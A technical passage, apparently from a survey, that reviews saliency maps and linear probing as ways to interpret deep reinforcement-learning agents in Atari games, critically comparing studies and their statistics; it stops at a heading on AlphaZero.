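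Object maps, which Iyer and colleagues published in 2018, hide whole objects instead of patches. The method finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of the game's objects, then paints over it with the background colour. It records the change in the action's estimated value, Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a), where s′ is the screen with the object hidden. The resulting map shows the effect of things a player would recognise and keeps the sign of the change, which squaring discards. However, the researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as an object.

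Attention maps come from a module built into the network, which assigns a weight to each region of the screen and passes information on in proportion to these weights. Researchers can read the weights directly. The method requires training a new agent with the module, so it can't explain an existing DQN or A3C agent. A high weight shows only that information from a region reached later layers, which may not use it.

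### Isolating the chosen action

The perturbation formula adds up changes across all the actions, including changes that don't affect what the agent does. In the example above, the blur lowers the probability of the first action from 0.82 to 0.57. If the blur had instead raised both outputs by 0.63, to (2.63, 1.13), the score would still be about 0.40. But the agent would behave exactly as before, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs.

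*Explain Your Move*, by Puri and colleagues, introduced a score called SARFA to separate these cases. It first converts the action values into shares that sum to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. For the chosen action â, it computes Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), the drop in that action's share after the perturbation. It then sets â aside, rescales the shares of the remaining actions to sum to 1, and measures how much they have shifted relative to one another. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score combines both parts:

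K = 1 / (1 + D),  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

S is low if the perturbation hardly affects the chosen action (Δp is small) or if it mainly changes the other actions relative to one another (K is small). With two actions, only one remains after excluding â, so D = 0 and K = 1. The original example gives Δp = 0.24 and S = 0.39, while raising both outputs equally gives S = 0.

For Atari, the evidence that SARFA is better is a set of example pictures from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, in which it highlights smaller regions than the blur method does. A more focused map is not necessarily more accurate. Puri and colleagues ran their numerical tests in chess, using 100 puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. SARFA picked out these pieces better than the two older methods did. This test measures agreement with human experts, and the moves being explained came from Stockfish,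 a conventional chess program that searches through possible moves, rather than a reinforcement-learning agent.

The paper also acknowledges limits that apply to perturbation maps in general. Blurring removes information, so it can't show that an empty space matters. It can produce impossible screens, such as Pong without a paddle. It also tests each patch separately. If an agent can read the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, blurring just one may have little effect, so both could look unimportant.

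### What the maps suggested in six games

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents for 40 million frames on each game. The agents had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. They played better than human baselines on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but played badly on Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro.

For the strong agents, the researchers watched three episodes of 2,000 frames with the maps overlaid. The Pong agent often won points with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. After the agent hit the ball, the highlight moved to it. The researchers concluded that the agent was carrying out a memorised sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it,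 which the researchers interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, the critic's map highlighted one part of the wall from when the agent started to dig a tunnel there until the tunnel was finished. The researchers had expected the map to highlight possible tunnel sites from early in the game.

The reading of the Pong map is doubtful because the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent's memory may still hold the ball's position from earlier frames. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's contents by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. The agent may therefore have been relying on remembered information about the ball when the map made the ball look unimportant. The second Pong picture shows a moment after the shot, when no movement of either paddle could change the outcome, so a strong response to the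 ball is little evidence of how the agent wins.

The researchers also applied the method to copies of the strong agents saved every ten million frames during training. Early maps were diffuse. In Breakout, the actor's map later concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's map on the corner where tunnels form. The half-trained Space Invaders agent mostly responded to the shield above its ship and seemed to fire without aiming. The Pong maps shifted only slightly toward the ball.

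Their most convincing test used agents with a known shortcut. At the top of the screen, they added pixels that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, then trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same place. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games. This confirms that the method can find a cue an agent uses, but the test was easy because the cue was always in the same place and directly encoded the move to copy.

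For the weak agents, the maps suggested what had gone wrong. The Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to respond to corridors it had cleared but not to the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, so the agent had little reason to learn to avoid them. The Frostbite agent responded to the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform it had to jump to next, and the Enduro agent responded to distant mountains instead of the car ahead. The researchers did not test these explanations by changing the games.

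### How often researchers test what they read from a map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers that cited the original work on the four kinds of map and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took salient regions to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims were supported by additional experiments.

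All three came from two papers. In one, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent left it uneaten. They also flipped the triangular formation of enemies in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the other paper, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned that it needed oxygen. When they watched it play, they found that it mostly died of suffocation.

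The 46 claims are not independent, since 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one claim. This is a higher proportion than the three of 46 claims that were tested, but the other nine papers tested none.

Atrey and colleagues also criticise how researchers word their claims. One paper explained that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. They recommend a standard form:

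{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

For example, the usual account of tunnelling in Breakout is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that this leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there. Each part of this account can be wrong separately. The bricks may be salient for another reason, or the agent may recognise the tunnel without aiming at it.

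### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Testing such a claim requires an intervention, and Atrey and colleagues argue that blurring is the wrong kind. The console draws each screen from the game's state. Blurring changes the picture but not the state, so it produces screens the game could never draw. The network never saw such screens in training, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally plays.

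Researchers can instead change the game state and have the game render the new screen. Mirroring the wall in Breakout, for example, moves the bricks and the tunnel but leaves the tunnel intact. Atrey and colleagues call this a semantics-preserving intervention because it doesn't change the concept being tested. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change the concept as well. Teleporting the player can do this, because it also changes the distance to every enemy.

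They ran their tests in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set every variable directly. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game in which the player traces paths around a board while avoiding enemies. After watching the agents play, they chose three claims to test, each with gradient, perturbation and object maps.

In Breakout, the researchers tested whether the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. If it did, moving the tunnel sideways should move the highlight too. They shifted the bricks, mirrored them, and moved the ball and paddle to the other side. The highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paper shows this result only in pictures, without numbers.

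This is evidence that the agent lacks a general concept of tunnels, but the map may still have been accurate. An agent that nearly always digs in the same place could learn that a gap there is valuable without learning anything about gaps elsewhere. A faithful map of that agent would change when the tunnel moved. The test also measured only which areas the map highlighted, so we don't know whether the agent still sent the ball towards the displaced tunnel.

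### The displayed score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The agent may have used the score to track where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps.

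All four changes affected the rewards the agent collected, some more than others, typically because it died earlier. Yet the score remained about as salient as before. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.27 for the resets, 0.14 for random numbers, 0.04 for the frozen score and 0.12 for the countdown. The paper's main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. All four are weak, since even the largest accounts for only 7.5% of the variation.

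As the saliency map suggested, the agent's play in Amidar depended on the score, which a human player has no need to look at. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to notice and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, object maps showed no consistent relationship between saliency and distance. The correlation was −0.28 for one of the five enemies, 0.12 for another and close to zero for two more. For the fifth, the paper gives −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, which looks like a misprint for −0.0298. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made no clear difference to their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

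Atrey and colleagues report that the other two kinds of map also showed no correlation, but their appendix doesn't support this for perturbation maps. In those maps, nearer enemies were more salient in all five cases, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect was significant only for the enemy with the largest sample (r = −0.13, p = 0.01). With so many tests, that one result could be chance, and successive frames are too similar to count as independent evidence. Still, the impression that near enemies stand out was partly correct for perturbation maps, the method most readers of these papers would know from Greydanus and colleagues' videos.

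The critique therefore covers only one algorithm and two games, a base as narrow as that of much of the work it criticises. It describes its choice of model as arbitrary and its contribution as the method of testing. It also selects its three claims for being atypical, interesting or popular. The results show that plausible readings of a map can fail, but not how often they do.

### Measuring whether a map is faithful

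Testing claims one at a time is slow, so Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used automatic tests in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each of four games, with one DQN agent per game. They chose two games that DQN plays well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite). The methods were Greydanus and colleagues' blur; SARFA; simple occlusion, which covers one square at a time with a plain colour; RISE, which applies many random masks; and LIME, which hides combinations of larger regions.

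The first test checks whether the map depends on what the agent has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of the output layer with random ones, then those of the layer before it, and so on, making a new map each time. The maps should change drastically, because a network with a random output layer no longer chooses its actions based on what it learned. Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random.

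To find the reason, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This result supports the criticism behind SARFA and makes sense mathematically, because even a random output layer tends to produce large overall changes when the layer below it changes a lot. A sum over all actions can therefore show which patches disturb the hidden representation without showing which ones matter for the decision.

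The second test checks whether the most salient pixels drive the agent's output. It starts with a black screen or random noise and uncovers the image 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, from most to least salient. If the map is faithful, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage, which reflects how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. The table compares their advantage results with those for maps made of random numbers.

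| Game | Starting screen | Blur | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Black | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Noise | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | Noise | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

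SARFA beat the random map in all four games when the test started from black, but lost to it in all four when the test started from noise. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between states, but the reversal is consistent. It happened because this version of SARFA used black patches to hide parts of the screen. Switching it to blurring raised its result on noise to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, but lowered its results on black to about the level of a random map. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of hiding parts of the screen, and which way is used can matter as much as the choice of saliency method.

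The best method also depended on which output was being explained. With black screens, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME did better. For the Q-value, occlusion was best in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and versions of LIME were best in the other two games. The other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected did. Both results could be right, because the score reflects how the game is going but is usually little help in deciding which way to move. *XRL-Bench* (2024) has since put measures of fidelity and stability into shared software, which makes comparisons easier to repeat, but researchers still have to choose which output to explain and which kind of perturbation to use.

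### Comparing agents' maps with human gaze

Saliency maps can also be compared with where people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used Atari-HEAD, a dataset of gaze from expert players who played almost frame by frame, with time to look around before each move. Agents reach screens that experts never do, so the researchers trained a network to predict where an expert would look on any screen. On new data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

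They then made blur maps for PPO agents in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, with five runs per game. Maps from different runs of the same game were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92. This is useful evidence for generalising from one run, although some of the agreement may come from the screens, since even untrained networks respond to conspicuous features.

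The correlation between saliency maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. Within each game, it also tracked the agent's score during training, with an average correlation of 0.81. That figure is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because it comes from ten saved copies of the agent per game and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

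Comparing fully trained agents avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues compared agents from Dopamine and the Atari Zoo that had been trained with C51, Rainbow, DQN, A2C, ES and a genetic algorithm. This is one of the few later uses of the Zoo's agents. Agents with more human-like maps again tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.74 in Freeway, 0.63 in Breakout and 0.55 in Seaquest, but only 0.30 in Frostbite, where it wasn't significant. They left out Montezuma's Revenge because most of the agents scored zero. The pattern held in four of five games and across three families of algorithm. However, each game had only 24 agents, and several shared an algorithm, so each correlation rests on fewer than 24 independent data points.

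Guo and colleagues also tried to use human gaze to diagnose agents' mistakes. They checked whether an agent's saliency map resembled human gaze more or less than usual in the frames just before it lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge the resemblance was weaker, and the agent seemed to overlook the enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest it was stronger. The Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but ran into it anyway. Greydanus and colleagues had used the same blur method on a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent and attributed its failures to ignoring the ghosts. The two studies used different algorithms and networks, so both diagnoses may be correct for the agents studied, but neither can be generalized to all Ms. Pac-Man agents.

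Human gaze is an imperfect standard for what an agent should use. People can keep an object in mind without looking at it, whereas an agent without much memory has to read it from the screen each time. The maps also varied with the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, and were most human-like overall at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9999, the Breakout agents responded to the number of remaining lives, which matters eventually but people rarely look at. Because the study used the original blur method, its maps may describe what disturbs the hidden layers better than what determines the action.

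More recent comparisons also find differences. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the agent's map extended to opponents and small items far from the player's character, while the map derived from human play stayed closer to it. *CR-Eyes* (2026) trained an agent that must choose where to look. The agent learned to look at its own character but still played poorly, so looking at a relevant object is not enough to play well.

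### A prediction that held up

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded to the criticism of saliency maps by replacing visual inspection with measurement. They trained A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents with identical networks on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, ten runs of each algorithm per game. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer:

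Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of a unit j, and qᵢⱼ is the contribution to it from unit i in the layer below. Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to these contributions until all of it reaches the pixels. The researchers then added up the relevance within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged it over the same 50 screens for every agent. Large or bright objects tend to receive more relevance regardless of what the agent has learned. Because the screens are the same, this bias affects all the agents alike, so differences between them must come from their weights.

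In Breakout, about 60% of the relevance in trained DQN and QR-DQN agents went to the bricks, compared with about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. This suggested that recolouring the bricks would hurt DQN and QR-DQN much more. In the test, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

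The maps differed between algorithms in all four games. The difference ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 means agents of different algorithms are as alike as agents of the same one, and 1 means the groups are completely separate. The main findings also held with three other kinds of map, including gradient and perturbation maps. However, the recolouring test covered only Breakout and compared just four algorithms. These split into two groups, so some other difference between value-based and policy-gradient agents could explain why one group was more fragile.

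A second experiment varied the reward but kept the same algorithm, A2C. In a custom version of Pong with two balls, some agents earned points for playing the second ball and others earned nothing for it. When Beylier and colleagues let 20 agents from each group reach only one ball at a time, the agents mostly went for the ball that had received more relevance. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. The agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went after it.

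### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps now rarely claim that a map alone explains an agent. Guo and colleagues accept that maps are exploratory and argue that they help researchers decide what to test. They think screens where the agent's map differs from human gaze are especially likely to suggest useful hypotheses, which researchers can then check by changing the game. Atrey and colleagues recommend much the same use, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much to trust a map before testing it.

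It is still unclear how good these hypotheses are. In the survey by Atrey and colleagues, all three claims that had been tested held up, but the three they tested themselves mostly failed. Both sets could be biased, since researchers may be more likely to publish a test that supports their claim, and critics may choose claims that look doubtful. The recolouring result in Breakout is more informative because the maps correctly predicted which agents would fail and which would not. A fairer estimate would require choosing claims at random, from many games and algorithms, and testing all of them.

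Researchers have to check saliency maps against an agent's behaviour, because nobody has an independent account of how a trained agent works. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanation methods on a system that people understand completely, the Atari console. They rebuilt it as software that gradients can flow through, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 games they tried. A researcher can use a gradient method to find which byte of the game's program is responsible for a pixel, then compare the answer with the known mechanism. So far, they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but one that succeeds could still fail on a trained network, which is organised very differently from a program that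 people wrote.

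## Probing: which facts about the game can be read from the network

Probing tests whether a specific fact about the game, such as the height of the ball, can be read from the network's hidden representation. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect an agent's output, but not what information the network extracts from them. Researchers can compute a probe's score automatically for any game with labelled data, because the emulator supplies the correct answer for every frame. A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing and fail on an agent that plays well, so the score needs careful interpretation.

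### Training a linear probe

The researcher first freezes the network, so that nothing in the procedure can change its weights. Then an agent plays the game. For each frame, the researcher stores the activations z of one hidden layer and the true value of the fact, read from RAM. The probe is a small model that learns to predict the true value from z. If the fact has several possible values, a linear probe gives each value k a weighted sum of the activations and converts the sums into probabilities:

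P(k | z) = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ).

Training adjusts only the probe's own weights, w and b. With 256 activations and 256 possible values, the probe has 65,792 weights, enough to fit accidental patterns in the training frames, so the researcher tests it on frames that were not used in training.

Researchers usually keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the fact itself. A large network trained directly on the screen would learn to find the ball, which would reveal nothing about the agent. For the same reason, probing can't show that a network has added information to its input. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that an encrypted image contains as much information as the original but is far harder for people to understand. A linear probe measures how accessible a fact is, and comparing it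 with a small nonlinear probe shows whether the layer holds the fact in a more complicated form.

### Why a probe needs baselines

If a variable has the same value in 40% of frames, a classifier that always guesses that value is right 40% of the time without using the network. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of this majority guess alongside the probe's result. Many also use F1, the combination of precision and recall used for the Atari Zoo's frame classifiers. Always guessing the most common value gives that value a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Every other value gets an F1 of 0, so the average F1 across values is below 0.4.

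A second baseline is the same network with its initial random weights. Random filters still respond differently to a ball on the left and a ball on the right, so much of the screen's layout can be read from their outputs. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) found that an untrained encoder placed similar states of a simulated robot close together. This baseline can change a study's conclusion. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the contents of the board better than a constant guess, but they did nearly as well on a randomised network.

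Other controls test the probe itself. For example, researchers can shuffle the labels so they no longer match the frames, then check that the probe fails.

### Labels for 22 Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, made this kind of test possible across many games. They used annotated listings of the games' code to find which byte of RAM held which variable. Their Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) labels 308 variables in 22 games, in five categories: the position of the player's character; the positions of small objects, such as balls and missiles; the positions of other objects; the score, clock, lives and other displays; and miscellaneous facts, such as whether each brick in Breakout is still there. The number of variables per game ranges from 5 in Pitfall, Q\*bert and River Raid to 41 in Asteroids.

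Each encoder turned a single full-size frame, rather than the usual stack of four, into 256 numbers. Anand and colleagues dropped variables that hardly changed and removed frames shared by the training and test sets. They trained a separate probe for each variable on 35,000 frames, used another 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 10,000.

"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" mainly compares methods that learn representations without rewards. On frames from random play, the mean F1 was 0.14 for always guessing the most common value, 0.44 for an untrained network, 0.68 for the paper's own method, ST-DIM, and 0.82 for a network trained directly on the labels. ST-DIM trains a network to recognise which frames and patches follow one another. Small objects were the hardest category, with an F1 of 0.19 for the untrained network and 0.51 for ST-DIM.

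### Trained agents scored below untrained networks

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents that had trained for 50 million frames. All the probes in this comparison used frames from these agents' play, with a fifth of the moves replaced by random ones for variety. The mean F1 was 0.27 for the trained agents, 0.38 for untrained networks and 0.11 for the majority guess. The trained agent did worse than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. The table shows a selection of the games.

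| Game | Majority guess | Untrained network | Trained PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Asteroids | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Q\*bert | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Boxing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Mean of all 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A study of Tennis alone would have found that training with PPO makes the game's state much easier to read, while a study of Pong and Q\*bert would have found almost no effect. A selection of three games can also mislead. About 170 of the 1,540 possible sets would have given the trained agents the higher average, and all of them include Tennis.

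The Tennis result also looks odd for other reasons. The agent lost more points than it won. Its representation also scored higher than the network trained directly on the labels, which scored 0.61 on Tennis and was supposed to mark the upper limit. The frames from this agent's play may have been unusual, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

The pattern holds across many games, but the evidence comes from only one algorithm, one layer and one scoring method. The paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated runs, and it describes the result as preliminary.

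### Three explanations for the low scores

The trained networks may have done worse because the agents had learned too little. The PPO agents that supplied the frames earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and lost points in Private Eye. Three of these games are among the four with the largest gaps between the trained and untrained networks. Leaving out the four games where the agents gained no points raises the trained networks' mean to 0.29 and lowers the untrained networks' mean to 0.35. Failure to learn therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, since the trained networks also did worse than the untrained ones in Breakout and Boxing, which the agents played well.

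Another possibility is that training removes facts the agent doesn't need, which wouldn't happen in an untrained network. PPO trains the agent to choose good moves, and a good move often doesn't depend on the score or the exact position of a distant enemy. In the maze that Halvagal and colleagues studied, 30% of pairs of states had the same best action, so a policy could ignore many differences between states.

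A probe can score low on a fact that would help the agent. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied PPO agents that searched for food and were also trained to predict their own position. When agents were trained without this extra objective, probes recovered their position no better than chance, and the agents performed worse. Training on PPO's reward signal alone had not led the network to represent position, even though this information was useful.

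Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, separated these cases with small artificial tasks. In one, the agent chooses about half of the symbols in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the rest are random. The agent earns a reward if the number of 1s is even at the end. To play well, it has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even, which the current symbol doesn't show. Allchin first trained the same type of network directly on the answer to confirm that it could represent this fact. A2C agents earned no more than random play, and a probe beat the majority guess by about 0.01 to 0.02. PPO agents earned more, and their probes beat the majority guess by 0.13 to 0.20.

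Allchin also tested 103 tasks in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so an agent that loses track of the state can't easily recover. The probe failed in 86 of them. In most of these failures the agent also earned poor rewards, and it rarely earned high ones, so a low probe score usually meant that the agent had not learned the task. In Atari, a low probe score may not mean this, because the RAM holds many facts that a good player can ignore.

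The third explanation is that the probes tested for information in an awkward format. AtariARI treats the 256 possible values of a byte as unrelated categories, so a guess one pixel off counts as just as wrong as one at the other end of the screen. An agent whose network encodes an object's approximate position would therefore score poorly. Linear regression counts a near miss as a small error. *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (2022) used it because its games had continuous variables.

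The agent might also store relative positions. In Pong, it could steer by the difference in height between its paddle and the ball. If a layer held only this difference, no probe could recover either height from it. This explanation is plausible because the agent won 21 to 0, so it must have adjusted its paddle to something that moved, yet the probes' mean F1 was only 0.09. Probing the same agents for relative distances, with regression and at several layers, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

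### Do better probe scores go with better play?

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody had shown a link between probes for object positions and how well agents play. They proposed probing instead for whether the current frame brings a reward and which action an expert agent would take, neither of which needs labels from RAM. They tested both probes on encoders trained without rewards on recorded play from nine Atari games. Agents tended to play better when their reinforcement learning started from an encoder on which the reward probe did well. This link was statistically significant, and probing used up to 600 times less computing power than full training.

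This makes reward probes useful for choosing an encoder, but less useful for finding out what an agent has learned. Each data point is a pretraining method averaged over all nine games, so the correlation doesn't show that the probe works equally well in each game. A reward probe also doesn't show which objects the network uses to detect an upcoming reward.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, probed trained agents from two families of algorithm. Their agents solved a puzzle in which eight pieces of a picture slide around a three-by-three grid. At the start of each episode, the program picks a picture from a fixed pool, and a larger pool makes the pieces harder to recognise without changing the rules. The researchers trained three versions of PPO and eight of SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience, with five runs for each setting.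 Then they froze the encoders and probed them for the arrangement of the pieces.

With one picture in the pool, probes scored above 99% on nearly all versions. Probe accuracy fell to 67% for standard PPO with 20 pictures and to 56% for standard SAC with 50, and neither agent learned to solve the puzzle reliably at those pool sizes. Across all versions and pool sizes, probe accuracy correlated at −0.81 with the number of steps needed to learn the task, so agents with more readable encoders tended to learn faster.

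Much of this correlation probably arises because a larger pool makes both probing and learning harder. Among the eleven versions trained on five pictures, the correlation between the published averages is only about −0.3. In that group, PPO and SAC had similar probe accuracies (96.4% and 97.6%), but PPO needed 7.8 million steps and SAC 0.9 million. The study reports no baseline from untrained networks, so some of the high accuracies may owe little to training. Even agents with almost perfect probe scores nearly always failed on new pictures.

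The puzzle results seem to contradict the Atari results because the two tasks require different information. An agent needs the position of every piece to solve the puzzle, and the probe tests for those positions. Many of AtariARI's variables have little to do with choosing the next move.

### World models in Breakout and Pong

A world model is a network that learns to predict how a game will continue after each action. An agent can then practise inside the model instead of in the real game. Predicting the next screen requires information about where the ball is, so training puts more direct pressure on a world model than on a PPO agent to represent the ball's position.

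Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of these models, IRIS and DIAMOND, in Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols and predicts later symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND starts with a noisy image and removes the noise step by step until it has produced the next screen. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game, AtariARI's labels and two kinds of probe, a linear regression and a small nonlinear network. The score was

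R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1. Always predicting the average scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative result. The table shows the best layer for each fact in Breakout.

| Fact | Raw pixels | Untrained model | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
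| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | −1.21 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | −1.22 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | −1.14 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | −1.18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The high probe scores for the paddle and the displayed game score are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe can predict both just as well from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are evidence of learning, but the part of IRIS that compresses the screen already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions adds only 0.02.

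The untrained baseline is suspiciously weak. In AtariARI, probes on untrained networks beat guessing the most common value in all 22 games. Here, the probe on the untrained model did much worse than predicting the average, even for the paddle, which is clearly visible in the pixels. The regression may have overfitted, in which case the gap between the trained and untrained models overstates what training added.

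Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses the information. The intervention adds a multiple of the probe's direction ŵ to the activations h of one layer:

h′ = h + αŵ.

If ŵ is the direction for the ball's horizontal position, a larger α should make the model act as if the ball were farther to one side. Zhang found that the predicted symbols changed more as the size of α grew, with correlations of at least 0.96. The largest shift changed the predictions about 16 times as much along the paddle direction as along a ball direction.

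The intervention test is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Pushing a network's activations further in almost any direction tends to change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured how much the output changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The published interventions cover only one layer of IRIS in Breakout.

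Other studies have set stricter tests. Allchin compared each edit with a random one of the same size and checked whether the agent's action changed as the task's rules implied. *MetaOthello* (2026) altered a network's representation of an Othello board and checked whether the network's predictions matched the altered board. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) required an edit to produce the intended sequence of future states, and compared it with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

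In Breakout and Pong, both kinds of world model can represent the ball's position in a nearly linear form, but two simple ball-and-paddle games are too few and too similar to show how common this is. Even between these two games, the results differ. Linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 in Pong with IRIS and 0.98 with DIAMOND, well above the Breakout scores. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored 0.95 in Pong but −0.27 in Breakout. A nonlinear probe on the same layer scored 0.91 in Breakout, so the layer did encode the ball's position, but not in a linear form.

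The finding also doesn't hold for every world model. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), facts about the game were easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one only when the researchers heavily weighted an extra training objective that rewarded readable features. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by reporting each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels.

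### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

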